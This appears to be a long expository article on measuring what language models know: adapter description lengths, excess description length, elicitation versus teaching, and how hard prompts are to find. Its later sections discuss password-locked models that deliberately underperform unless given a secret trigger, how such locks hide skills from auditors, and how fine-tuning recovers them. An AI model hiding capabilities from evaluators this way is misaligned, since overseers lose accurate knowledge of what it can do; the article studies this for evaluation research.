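| One or two sentences of explanation | 3.9 million |
| Explanation of any length | 2.1 million |
| Python code | 1.5 million |

The largest adapter has about 3,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, even though the model and the dataset of questions were the same throughout. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used one training set for mathematics, so training on solutions in another style might have produced shorter programs.

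They also relied on supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and training rewards the correct ones. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to raise the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76 to 91 per cent by training only 13 numbers, which take 208 bits. Supervised training of 13 numbers reached 83 per cent. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

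In a second experiment with harder training problems, 13 numbers raised the GSM8K score from 88.2 to 91.8 per cent, so the gain depends heavily on the baseline. This model had also already been post-trained, and the script that applies the 13 numbers would take thousands of bits. Still, the result suggests that reinforcement learning could find much shorter adapters for the pre-trained models too.

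Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their own programs by combining a few training examples with a few learned numbers that controlled how strongly each batch of examples changed each layer. This brought no improvement. They say it's unclear whether their curves are close to the true minimum or this method failed. The other experiments make it more plausible that the method failed, at least for the longer programs.

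### The missing baseline

All these lengths are estimates of $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$. The information a model holds about a task also depends on $C(T_\delta)$, the length without any model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't estimate $C(T_\delta)$ but assume it is large for their tasks.

The assumption seems reasonable for GSM8K. Checking a proposed answer to a word problem requires working out the right one, so a program can't just try answers until a checker accepts one. The untrained network's score of 1.1 per cent is also weak evidence for the assumption.

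The assumption is much less plausible for IFEval. A typical task is to explain some concept without using commas, and the scorer checks only the commas. A program without a language model could look for phrases like "no commas" in the request and print filler text that obeys them. If covering the common rules took 20,000 characters (an illustrative figure), the program would be 160,000 bits long, far below the 25 million bits that Olmo3-7B needed for its best score. The untrained network scored 26.6 per cent on this test, so a good part of the score requires little or no knowledge of language.

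Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that $I(T_\delta; \theta)$ could help decide whether it is safe to publish a model's weights. If the weights hold little information about a dangerous task, publishing them doesn't make the task much easier. But nobody can calculate $I(T_\delta; \theta)$ without the baseline. A short program that makes the model do the task would still be a clear warning, but failing to find one would not show that the weights are safe.

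### What post-training changed

Post-training is the final stage of training, when a model learns to follow instructions and give useful answers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared pre-trained and post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent on GSM8K and from 49.6 to 70.5 per cent on IFEval.

Program length changed more. Pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed a program of 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further gain. The paper's conclusion describes this length as less than a kilobyte, but 10,000 bits is 1.25 kilobytes. The Python script accounts for a good part of that length.

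Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes abilities from pre-training easier to reach. But the shortest program would also get shorter if post-training had taught the model what the longer program used to supply, because in both cases information that was in the program is now in the weights.

The training data was certainly large enough to teach the models something. For both models, post-training included material based on GSM8K's training problems and on IFEval's rules, which the paper mentions as a possible partial explanation. The two versions of Olmo3-7B also differ by more than post-training, because the later one went through 150 billion tokens of *mid-training* and training on long documents. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report that this data takes up 600 gigabytes, and the post-training data another 180.

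Ettinger and colleagues report that mid-training raised Olmo3-7B's average score on a group of mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8, before any post-training. When they tried different mixtures of mid-training data, a mixture without mathematics, code or worked reasoning averaged 27.5, compared with 57.3 for the mixture they eventually chose. The mathematical content was therefore important, and training for longer on other text did not replace it.

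Copied test problems are a less likely explanation for that jump. Ettinger and colleagues found all of GSM8K in their candidate mid-training data and removed it, and the model did slightly better on GSM8K without it. They relay a suggestion that the copies were formatted differently from the test.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that a higher score doesn't show whether training brought out a skill or created one. They ask instead whether the earlier model could already produce the behaviour within a realistic budget, for example by sampling many answers and keeping the best. To apply that test to Olmo3-7B, we would have to sample the pre-trained model repeatedly on the problems that only the later version solves reliably. The pre-trained model's score of 67.6 per cent with a 5-million-bit program doesn't answer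 the question, because a program of that length could itself have taught the model some of the mathematics.

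## Fine-tuning on a few bits: telling elicited skills from taught ones

A few hundred bits seem far too few to teach a model mathematics, so if a change that small makes it good at the subject, that suggests the model already had the skill.

Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues looked for very small changes of this kind in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025). They chose parameters of pre-trained models at random, trained only those, and compared the result with full fine-tuning, which trains every parameter. If $s_0$ is the pre-trained model's score, $s_1$ the score after full fine-tuning and $s$ the score after the small change, the share of the gap recovered is

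$$\frac{s - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}$$

If a model scores 20 per cent before training, 80 per cent after full fine-tuning and 50 per cent after training only a few parameters, the smaller change has recovered half the gain from full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of this gain, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. Ordinary adapters train several orders of magnitude more parameters.

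A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters and the share recovered across types of task and model families, including reasoning models. To illustrate, a logistic curve in the logarithm of the number of parameters that passes through 50 per cent at 100 parameters and 95 per cent at 10,000 would give 19 per cent at 10 and 81 per cent at 1,000. Donoway and colleagues call their figures upper bounds on the number of parameters needed, and describe the method only as "a potential route" to telling elicitation from teaching.

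### Parameters and bits

A parameter count is a poor measure of information unless the precision is fixed. A hundred parameters take 1,600 bits to write down at 16 bits each, and 3,200 at 32. With unlimited precision, the digits of a single parameter could encode a whole answer key.

The random choice of parameters also matters. Specifying which 100 of a model's 8 billion parameters to change takes about 2,765 bits, more than the 1,600 bits needed for their 16-bit values. A random choice needs only the seed of a random number generator, but if someone had searched for the best 100, their positions could have carried much of the information.

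Storing the trained numbers at lower precision doesn't necessarily reduce the total bits needed for a given level of performance. Morris and colleagues, who improved a model's performance at mathematics by training 13 numbers, also compared numerical precisions on a 3-billion-parameter model. At the same total size in bytes, 32-bit numbers worked better than twice as many 16-bit ones.

Where the parameters act can matter more than their precision. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* compared a LoRA adapter with *prompt tuning*, which trains a set of vectors that the model reads like extra prompt tokens. Each method had slightly under 40,000 parameters. The adapter, on the network's feed-forward layers, could memorise about 118,000 bits of random data, while the trained prompt could memorise only about 7,000.

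### Excess description length

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Hailey Joren, Fabien Roger and Jan Leike count bits instead of parameters. They measure how much a model learns from a set of questions with correct answers. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Take the probability that the untrained-on-this-task model gives to the first correct answer, and convert it to a code length.
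2. Train the model on that example, then use the updated model to find the code length of the second answer. Continue through the whole dataset once and add up the code lengths.
3. Finish training, with more passes through the data if they help.
4. Measure the final model's average code length on new questions, multiply it by the number of training examples, and subtract.

What remains is the *excess description length*, or EDL. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the $i$-th question and answer, $\theta_{i-1}$ the model just before it trains on them, and $\theta^*$ the final model. For $n$ examples,

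$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 P_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

where $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average code length of an answer to a new question.

Here is an invented example with four training questions:

| Question | Probability of the correct answer before training on it | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 in 2 | 1 |

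The first pass takes 7 bits. If the final model needs half a bit per answer on new questions, four new answers take 2 bits, and the EDL is 7 − 2 = 5 bits.

The first pass compresses the answers in the same way as the training examples in the previous section's programs. Anyone who has the initial model, the training settings and the questions therefore needs only about 7 more bits to reproduce the final weights. Later passes add no bits because they reuse the same answers.

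If coin flips decide the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, encoding the answers during the first pass takes about 1,000 bits. The model may memorise every answer in later passes, but encoding 1,000 new coin flips still takes at least 1,000 bits, so the EDL is about zero. It can be negative if the model becomes overconfident about new answers.

EDL leaves out whatever doesn't help with new questions, but the memorised coin flips are still in the weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) analyses a related quantity, which subtracts the final model's code length on the training answers instead of on new ones. For the memorised coin flips, this would be about 1,000 bits. The paper proves that this quantity is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters, under a code that reflects which parameters the training algorithm tends to produce from the given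 inputs.

EDL also depends on how fast the model learns. Suppose a lower learning rate raises the four code lengths to 3, 3, 2 and 2 bits, but later passes still produce an equally good final model. The EDL is then 8 bits instead of 5. In an extreme case, a slow learner could use one excess bit on each of 1,000 answers, for an EDL of 1,000 bits, while training only 13 parameters that hold at most 208 bits. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL depends on the training procedure and recommend keeping the procedure fixed in comparisons.

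### One rule or a hundred facts

The same paper uses simplified learners to show how elicitation and teaching should differ. In one case, the learner starts with eight possible rules for the answers, one of which is correct, and assigns them equal probability. Its first example is a question on which every rule gives a different answer. Encoding the correct answer takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, and the learner predicts perfectly from then on. The total EDL therefore stays at 3 bits as examples are added, while the EDL per example falls from 3 bits to 1.5, then 1, and so on.

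In the paper's picture of elicitation, a pre-trained model has several ways to respond to a task, and the example shows it which one to use. Picking one of 1,000 ways would take only about 10 bits.

Donoway and colleagues add that an example with a yes-or-no answer can contribute at most one bit, but this limit holds only on average. Suppose only one of the eight rules gives the answer "yes", so the learner assigns "yes" a probability of one in eight. If that rule is correct, the answer takes 3 bits. If another rule is correct, the answer is "no", which takes 0.19 bits and leaves seven possible rules. The average is 0.54 bits.

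Somebody who knows the correct rule can choose a question that singles it out, or even one that describes it in words. EDL doesn't count this help, because it includes only the bits for the answers, whereas the programs with compressed training examples had to contain the questions as well.

For teaching, the paper uses the coupon collector's problem, which asks how long it takes to collect a full set of coupons that arrive at random. A task consists of $K$ separate facts, and each example involves one of them. Answers take $\Delta$ extra bits until the learner has seen the relevant fact. After $n$ examples, about $e^{-n/K}$ of the facts are still unknown. The extra bits on the first pass add up to about $K\Delta(1-e^{-n/K})$, and those on $n$ new questions to $n\Delta e^{-n/K}$, so

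$$\text{EDL} \approx \Delta\left[K\left(1-e^{-n/K}\right) - n\,e^{-n/K}\right]$$

For 100 facts at 10 bits each, this gives:

| Training examples | EDL in bits | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 90 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 264 | 2.6 |
| 179 | 534 | 3.0 |
| 300 | 801 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

The figure per example rises until the learner has acquired about five-sixths of the facts, then falls because most examples repeat a fact it already has.

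After 10 examples, the learner has picked up nine or ten facts, or about 95 bits, but the EDL is only 5 bits because those facts rarely help with new questions. A small EDL therefore doesn't show that training elicited a skill. The proposed test is how EDL per example changes as the dataset grows. It should fall from the start if training elicits a skill, and rise at first if training teaches one.

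### Results for real models

*Bits That Count* reports that elicitation and teaching follow distinct patterns in several model families, on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the relevant knowledge, a few bits from a single example were often enough for it to reach a large fraction of its maximum performance. Teaching a skill to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

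Donoway and colleagues summarise experiments that tested whether prior knowledge causes the difference by controlling what models knew beforehand. The researchers first taught models multiplication in operator notation, then measured how much information a target task required. The advance teaching reduced this amount by a factor of about 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from the one expected for teaching to the one expected for elicitation. In another check, they shuffled the correct answers among the questions, and the EDL fell to nearly zero. The models had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories families.

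They also report that an adapter needs more parameters per bit of EDL to match full fine-tuning when training elicits a skill than when it teaches one. Adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning once the EDL exceeded roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicited skills, and 1 bit or more for taught skills. For an adapter with 100,000 parameters, that is 1,000 to 10,000 bits for an elicited skill and at least 100,000 for a taught one.

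The lower limit probably doesn't come from small adapters running out of storage, because LoRA adapters can memorise 2 to 3.4 bits of random data per parameter. Donoway and colleagues leave the theoretical basis of both limits as an open question.

### New rules that take few bits

The multiplication experiment is good evidence that prior knowledge reduces the number of bits a model needs. But a model that needs few bits didn't necessarily have the skill already, because some new skills are simple enough to teach with few bits.

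Suppose we invent an operation, $a \star b = 2a + b$, and train a model on a few examples. The model has never seen the symbol used this way. If it assigns equal probability to 1,000 candidate formulas, identifying the correct one takes about 10 bits. EDL per example would fall almost from the start, as it did with the eight rules, so the test would classify the new operation as elicited.

One could reply that the model already knew how to multiply and add, and that the examples only specified how to combine the two. That is reasonable, but "elicited" then no longer means that the model had the whole skill, only that the missing part has a short description given what the model knows. The coupon formula has the same limitation. Its rising phase comes from learning many separate facts, so a task with one new fact has no rising phase.

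A baseline would help here, as it would for the task-complexity measurements. We could teach the same operation to a model that has never learned arithmetic. If that model also needs about 10 bits, the skill is easy to describe. If it needs a million bits, the first model's earlier training supplied most of the information the task required.

Donoway and colleagues only partly answer this objection. They say that EDL measures improved prediction and doesn't reveal whether the improvement came from understanding, memorisation or pattern matching. But in their model of elicitation, the learner has all eight rules from the beginning, so the model can't represent a simple rule that is new to the learner.

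They do discuss another way a new skill can produce a low EDL. If a rule saves 10 bits on a type of question that makes up 1 per cent of the test, it lowers the average code length by only 0.1 bits. The model may have learned a great deal about those questions, but the EDL will hardly show it. A tester who cares about a rare but dangerous request would have to measure it separately.

For some safety decisions, it doesn't matter where the skill came from. If 10 bits of training are enough to make a model do something harmful, an attacker needs very little information, whether those bits elicit the skill or complete it.

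### Old skills that take many bits

A model may also need many bits to show a skill it already has. Suppose it translates medical letters well, but a hospital accepts only translations that use its own 300 abbreviations. If each abbreviation takes 15 bits to specify, the model has to learn 4,500 bits before it can produce a translation the hospital accepts.

To handle formatting, Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the code length of the answer, leaving out fixed phrases such as "The answer is", or teaching the format beforehand with instructions or examples. This works when the format surrounds the answer, but less well for the hospital, because the abbreviations are part of the translation.

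Formatting also makes the trend harder to interpret. The main text of their paper predicts that EDL per example may fall while the model learns the format and then rise as it learns the skill. In the appendix's simplified calculation, it instead rises while the model learns both, possibly plateaus, and falls once the model has finished learning. Neither an early rise nor an early fall is decisive unless format is separated from content.

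Morris and colleagues' results may contain a real example. They trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning and compared small updates with full training on six mathematics benchmarks. The general Instruct model started at an average of 40.3 per cent, and training just 196 parameters produced 87 per cent of the gain from full training. The specialised Math model started at 37.2 per cent, but training the same number of parameters produced only 29 per cent of its full-training gain. The Math model may already have been able to do the mathematics but needed more training to present its answers in the form the scorer required, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

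Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, which is also hard to explain. Morris and colleagues suggest that architecture or pre-training may be responsible, and note evidence that Qwen had already seen similar problems. If so, a small update would indicate prior exposure, but perhaps to the benchmark's kind of question rather than to mathematics in general.

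The number of bits also depends on the training method. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, supervised training on three-digit addition stored about three times as much information about the particular examples as reinforcement learning at the same accuracy. Morris and colleagues argue that imitating a worked solution makes a model absorb irrelevant details, while a reward depends only on whether the answer is right. EDL is so far defined only for supervised training, and Donoway and colleagues say that extending it to reinforcement learning needs further work.

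A developer can also deliberately make a skill take many bits to elicit. For example, a model trained to perform a task only after a random 256-bit password has the whole skill, but a prompt must supply all 256 bits to unlock it.

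## Passwords: prompts that are short but costly to find

The cipher AES can encrypt a message of any length with a 128-bit key. Anyone who has the key can decrypt the message almost instantly, but an attacker without it has to guess among $2^{128}$ keys, which would take about five billion billion years on average at a trillion guesses a second.

A developer could build a model that contains an encrypted text and decrypts it when a prompt supplies the key. If the text takes a million bits to describe without the model, a 128-bit prompt saves about 99.99 per cent of them, compared with 97 per cent for the 60-bit request for software in the first worked example. By the two-part count, the model is therefore excellent at producing this text, although nobody without the key will get it to do so.

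Including running time in the complexity measure doesn't change the result, just as it doesn't for the output of a pseudorandom generator. Given the encrypted version, Levin's $Kt$ is only about 150 bits plus the fixed length of the decryption program. But a blind search for such a description takes around $2^{150}$ steps, which is infeasible.

Pass, who compares a powerful one-token prompt to a short key, cites *Symmetry of information and one-way functions* (Mocas and Longpre, 1993). Symmetry of information is the rule that one string contains almost exactly as much information about a second string as the second contains about the first. According to *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information* (Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues, 2023), the 1993 paper proved that this rule fails under time limits if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy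 to compute but hard to reverse.

### Models trained to need a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained capable language models, such as a 7-billion-parameter coding model from DeepSeek, on two sets of examples. In one set, a password appeared before and after each problem, and the answers were good. In the other, there was no password, and the answers came from a much weaker model. The trained models did well with the password and badly without it. The researchers then tried to recover the good performance without the password.

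Greenblatt and colleagues mainly tested coding, competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Where the answer was a long text, further training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations weren't much better than 4. MMLU needed a few hundred. They suggest that a full response is more informative than a multiple-choice answer and harder to memorise. A choice among four options carries about two bits, so 300 answers carry around 600, while one worked program can carry thousands.

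Poor demonstrations recovered less of the hidden performance. After training on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B itself but never reached their hidden level, however many demonstrations they got. On the bug explanations, even good demonstrations left a large gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate their style well. When the researchers had no good demonstrations but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the performance if the model's first attempts were good enough.

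Training on one skill could also unlock others, including some behind different passwords. The training may have weakened a general tendency to give poor answers, and it evidently worked without revealing a password. The lock is therefore much weaker than a cipher, which nobody can get around by studying a few decrypted messages.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) tried to make password-locked models harder to unlock with circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal representations to stop it from producing certain outputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting without the password still recovered the full capability of both the circuit-broken models and the older locked models, so the password was not the only prompt that worked. Steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, failed on the same questions. On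 code generation, only fine-tuning unlocked the circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

### How many tries a short prompt can take

Now suppose that only one prompt works, a random string of tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and that a computer can test a million prompts a second. Trying all the candidates takes this long:

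| Tokens | Length in bits | Candidates | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | $10^5$ | a tenth of a second |
| 2 | 33 | $10^{10}$ | under 3 hours |
| 3 | 50 | $10^{15}$ | 32 years |
| 4 | 66 | $10^{20}$ | 3 million years |
| 6 | 100 | $10^{30}$ | 32 million billion years |

By the standards of the earlier examples, every prompt in the table is short. Even the six-token one takes 100 bits, not much more than the 60-bit request any programmer might type. But while a two-token password is fairly easy to find by guessing, a six-token password is practically impossible to find that way.

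If a working prompt is $b$ bits long, anyone who can recognise a correct answer can find one within about $2^b$ tries by testing prompts in order of length. This is an upper bound, since the search may end much sooner if other prompts also work.

The cap also suggests setting the threshold that the two-part count left open at the base-2 logarithm of the number of tries somebody can afford. Suppose each try costs a hundredth of a cent. A million dollars then buys $10^{10}$ tries, enough to find any prompt of up to about 33 bits. A hundred times as much money adds only about 6.6 bits.

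A threshold based on the length of the solution would give odd results. If a prompt had to be at most a tenth as long as the solution, a 100,000-bit password would pass for a million-bit text, though nobody could ever guess it. A 40-bit prompt for a 300-bit answer would fail, though the computer in the table could find the prompt in about 13 days. The solution's length still matters because, unless the prompt is much shorter than the solution, the solution may have come from the prompt.

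### What the searcher knows

Somebody who already has the answer can use it to guide the search. The optimiser in the famous-quotations example could use near misses because they raised the probability of the target text. It found its four-token prompt for the line from *Hamlet* even though a vocabulary the size of Pythia's allows about $6 \times 10^{18}$ four-token strings, far more than any optimiser can try. Such a search is pointless as a way to get an answer that is already known, but it is useful when a prompt found using the answers to some problems also works on others.

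A searcher who doesn't know the answer may still have a verifier, as with the factors of a large number or a program that has to pass tests. If the verifier returns only "pass" or "fail", a wrong password gives no clue to the right one, and finding a six-token password can take all $10^{30}$ tries. If the searcher could confirm each token in turn, six tokens would take at most 600,000 tries. Reinforcement learning depends on feedback of this sort. It needs a model that at least occasionally does well, because there is nothing to reward if every attempt fails.

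A person who doesn't know the answer and can't check one can't tell when to stop searching. The ten billion two-token prompts may produce ten billion different answers, and the correct one doesn't stand out. A working prompt helps this person only if they would have written it anyway and trusted the result, so the relevant measure for them is how often the model is right when they ask in their usual way.

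The searcher's resources matter as much as their knowledge. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* considers testers who stand in for people who might misuse a model. The testers' results put an upper bound on what those people could achieve only if the testers are more capable. A team of 100 full-time contractors might outdo any likely group of lone terrorists, for example, but not the whole open-source community. Outsiders who can make 1,000 times as many tries as the testers did can find prompts about 10 bits longer.

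### Deciding whether a working prompt exists

Lijia Yu and colleagues prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that deciding whether there is a prompt to find is *NP-complete*. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a quick method for solving any one of them would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP.

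The problem is to decide whether any prompt within a given length limit brings a given transformer to a target loss on a set of questions with known correct answers. The loss is the average code length of the correct answers, so it is low when the model gives them high probability. The length limit must be at most a fixed power of the answers' length, so that a proposed prompt can be checked quickly by running the model on it. Finding the best prompt is at least as hard as this decision problem. The result still holds for a single question and answer, and with greedy decoding.

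The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a search for a prompt. In 3-SAT, we have to make every clause in a list true by choosing a value for each variable, as in

$$(a \lor b \lor \lnot c) \land (\lnot a \lor \lnot b \lor c)$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", and $\lnot$ means "not". Setting $a$ true, $b$ false and $c$ true works here. To see the idea in simplified form, imagine a transformer that reads a list of trues and falses from its prompt, checks the clauses, and gives the required answer only if all of them hold. A working prompt then exists exactly when the formula has a solution. With 100 variables there are $2^{100}$ possible lists, about as many as there are six-token prompts.

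Yu and colleagues have to build a special transformer for each formula. Their theorem rules out a method that is fast for every transformer and every task, unless every problem in NP has a fast method. It doesn't show how hard finding a prompt is for a model trained on ordinary text. 3-SAT itself is often easy in practice, and engineers routinely use software to solve instances with many thousands of variables.

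If the length limit leaves room for the answer itself, a prompt can include the answer and tell an instruction-following model to repeat it. We therefore want to know whether a prompt much shorter than the answer can also produce it.

NP-completeness also doesn't guarantee that a password is safe. A cipher has to resist attack for nearly every key, but a problem can be NP-complete even if only some cases are hard. The theorem also concerns a fixed target, so a prompt that does almost as well may still be easy to find. In the next experiment, there were many such prompts.

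### Trying every prompt on a small model

If a model is small enough, researchers can try every prompt up to a given length. In *Why is prompting hard?*, Li Kevin Wenliang and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with models that predict sequences of zeros and ones, searching all prompts of up to 5, 10 or 15 symbols. The search was easy because there are only 65,534 prompts of up to 15 symbols. The team collected over 250,000 optimal prompts across more than 1,000 predictors and many settings.

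In one setting, half the training sequences came from a coin that gives a one 20 per cent of the time, and half from a coin that gives a one 70 per cent of the time. The task was to find a prompt that makes the model predict the 70 per cent coin. The best prompt consists entirely of ones, although the obvious choice is a typical run of that coin, such as seven ones and three zeros in some order.

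We can see why by calculating the odds that an ideal predictor gives to the 70 per cent coin. Each one in the prompt multiplies them by $0.7/0.2 = 3.5$, and each zero by $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$. After a prompt with $n_1$ ones and $n_0$ zeros, the odds are

$$3.5^{\,n_1} \times 0.375^{\,n_0}$$

A typical run of seven ones and three zeros gives odds of about 339 to 1. Five ones alone give higher odds, 525 to 1, because the zeros in the typical run are evidence for the wrong coin. Ten ones give about 276,000 to 1.

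This prompt works only because of the training data. If every possible coin bias had been equally likely in training, the ideal predictor would assign a 92 per cent probability to another one after seeing ten ones, rather than 70 per cent.

Wenliang and colleagues also tested whether a search finds the best prompt for a task when it has only a limited sample of that task, as any real search does. They drew between 10 and 10,000 sequences and picked the prompt that did best on them. With prompts of up to 5 symbols, the search mostly found the task's best prompt when the sequences were long. With prompts of up to 10 symbols, it often failed for transformers, even with the largest samples. In some settings, more data made it less likely to find the best prompt.

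Many prompts were nearly as good as the best one, so small chance differences in the sample decided which of them scored best. This hardly matters to someone who only wants good predictions, since any of the top prompts will do, but it matters more to someone who interprets the winning prompt or reports its length as a property of the model.

A random password is hard to find because there are too many candidates to try, although the right one is unmistakable once tried. In the coin experiments, anyone could try all the candidates, but it was hard to tell the best ones apart. Either problem can make a prompt hard to find, but its length in bits measures only the number of candidates.

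Demonstrations weren't a reliable shortcut either. In a game where a player repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs, prompting a model with an expert's moves worked less well than the best prompt. The researchers describe their tasks as drastic simplifications of language and make no definite claims about large models. But *Why Prompt Design Matters and Works* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that searching for the best prompt improved results on reasoning tasks by more than 50 per cent, and that a generic instruction such as "think step by step" can severely hinder a model. A low score with an ordinary prompt may therefore be due more to the prompt than to the model's limitations.

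### The safe and its combination

A woman stands in front of a locked safe and doesn't know the combination. She is physically able to turn the dial through the sequence that would open it, yet most people would say that she can't open the safe until somebody tells her the numbers.

The answer becomes less clear if she has time. A combination of three numbers from 0 to 99 has a million possibilities, or about 20 bits. At ten seconds a try, she would need at most 116 days, and half that on average. Trying every six-number combination would take more than 300,000 years. We would naturally say that she can open the three-number safe with enough patience but can't open the six-number one.

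A password-locked model raises the same question, this time with two parties involved. The model writes good code when given the password, but the user doesn't know the password. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, separate claims about what a model can do from claims about what a user can do with it. "The model can write the code" may then be true while "you can get the code from the model" is false.

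People who build and test models usually seem to hold that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds across a range of tasks under *some* set of background conditions. These conditions include the way a tester turns a task into a prompt, so adding a password counts as one. The definition doesn't require that anybody knows the right conditions or could find them, and on this view the locked model clearly has the skill.

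Harding and Sharadin also think the usual view is too generous, but for another reason. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the correct sum without adding anything. They therefore consider only outputs that are best explained as attempts at the task. One test is whether replacing 23 with 24 changes the answer, as it should, and replacing "+" with "plus" leaves it the same. On their account, a model has the ability if, under some background conditions, its attempts reliably succeed.

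The added condition separates a locked skill from a locked text. When a locked coding model gets the password, it writes a different program for each problem, so it meets the condition. The model with the encrypted text prints the same million bits whatever else the prompt contains, so it fails. If the text is the proof of one theorem, for example, the key won't help with a slightly different theorem. The two-part count for a single answer doesn't distinguish the two models, because a short prompt saves a huge number of bits in both cases.

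The new condition doesn't limit how hard the right prompt may be to find, though. Under the definition, a model has the ability if suitable conditions exist. But in the same paper's testing procedure, the tester tries several sets of conditions and concludes that the ability is absent if none of them works. A tester who didn't try the password would reach a conclusion that is wrong under the paper's own definition.

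Greenblatt and colleagues also count a locked skill as one the model possesses, as long as some "reasonable" prompt elicits it. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't effectively provide the skill. For example, a prompt testing whether a model can translate French words may ask it to act as a professional translator but may not include a French dictionary. Greenblatt and colleagues call a skill *hidden* from a person who doesn't know a prompt that elicits it. A locked skill can therefore be hidden from an auditor but available to the developer who chose the password.

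The best reason to count the skill as a capability is that passwords don't stay hard to find. Somebody may leak one, or a better optimiser may find a different prompt that works. In the experiments, training the model on a single demonstration was often enough to bring out the skill. A tester who had certified that the skill was absent would have been wrong from the start.

But a word like "can" is also supposed to help people predict what will happen. If no user ever types the password, predicting that the model will write bad code will always be right. Harding and Sharadin allow for this with *deployment-specific* abilities, which hold fixed whatever can't vary in the setting where people use the model. For instance, a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to write harmful text but lacks that ability in deployment, because the filter makes the output impossible.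 A password is a harder case because users are free to type anything, so good code is still possible, though extremely unlikely.

Much of the disagreement disappears if we specify, for every claim of ability, who is searching for the prompt and how much effort they can use. The locked model can write good code for the developer in one try, for anyone with the weights after a little training, and perhaps for nobody else within $10^{20}$ tries. But to make such claims, we need a way to work out how many tries a given group of people would need.

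### Weighting prompts by how likely people are to write them

The number of possible token strings is a poor guide to how hard a prompt is to find. Finding a 60-bit request for software by blind guessing would take $2^{60}$ guesses, but a programmer who wants the software can type the request immediately. Cosma's restriction to plausible prompts excludes gibberish but treats all readable prompts alike. A more flexible fix is to measure a prompt by how likely people would be to write it.

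Let $D(p)$ be the probability that a person who wants a certain task done writes the prompt $p$. The prompt's length is then $-\log_2 D(p)$ bits, so a prompt that one in eight such people would write is 3 bits long.

With this measure, $b$ bits correspond to about $2^b$ tries. If we draw prompts at random from $D$, one with probability $2^{-b}$ appears after $2^b$ draws on average. If we instead try the most probable prompts first, we reach it within $2^b$ tries, because at most $2^b$ prompts can have probability $2^{-b}$ or more.

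Usually several prompts work, and each works only some of the time. If $A(p)$ is the probability that a judge or a verifier accepts the model's answer to $p$, the chance of success on one try is

$$S = \sum_p D(p)\,A(p)$$

and the average number of tries is $1/S$. Here is an invented example with three kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Chance that a person writes it | Chance of an accepted answer | Product |
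|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Careful request with an example | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Request with the password | $2^{-40}$ | 1 | $2^{-40}$ |

The total probability is 0.0052, which is 7.6 bits or about 190 tries, and nearly all of it comes from the careful request. If the developer locks the model so that only the password works, the figure rises to 40 bits, or about a trillion tries. Bits have a similar meaning in Pass, where $b$ bits means $2^b$ times as many tries, but Pass fixes the prompt, so only the model's sampling is random. In this version, the user's choice of prompt is also random.

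The repair handles some of the earlier problem cases well. People who don't know a theorem's proof will almost never write a prompt containing it, so that prompt is extremely long by this measure. The measure also gives a sensible length to a password in plain English. A sentence about the weather may take only 15 bits to encode as English, but hardly anybody would put it before a request for code, so its probability for this task could be far lower than $2^{-15}$.

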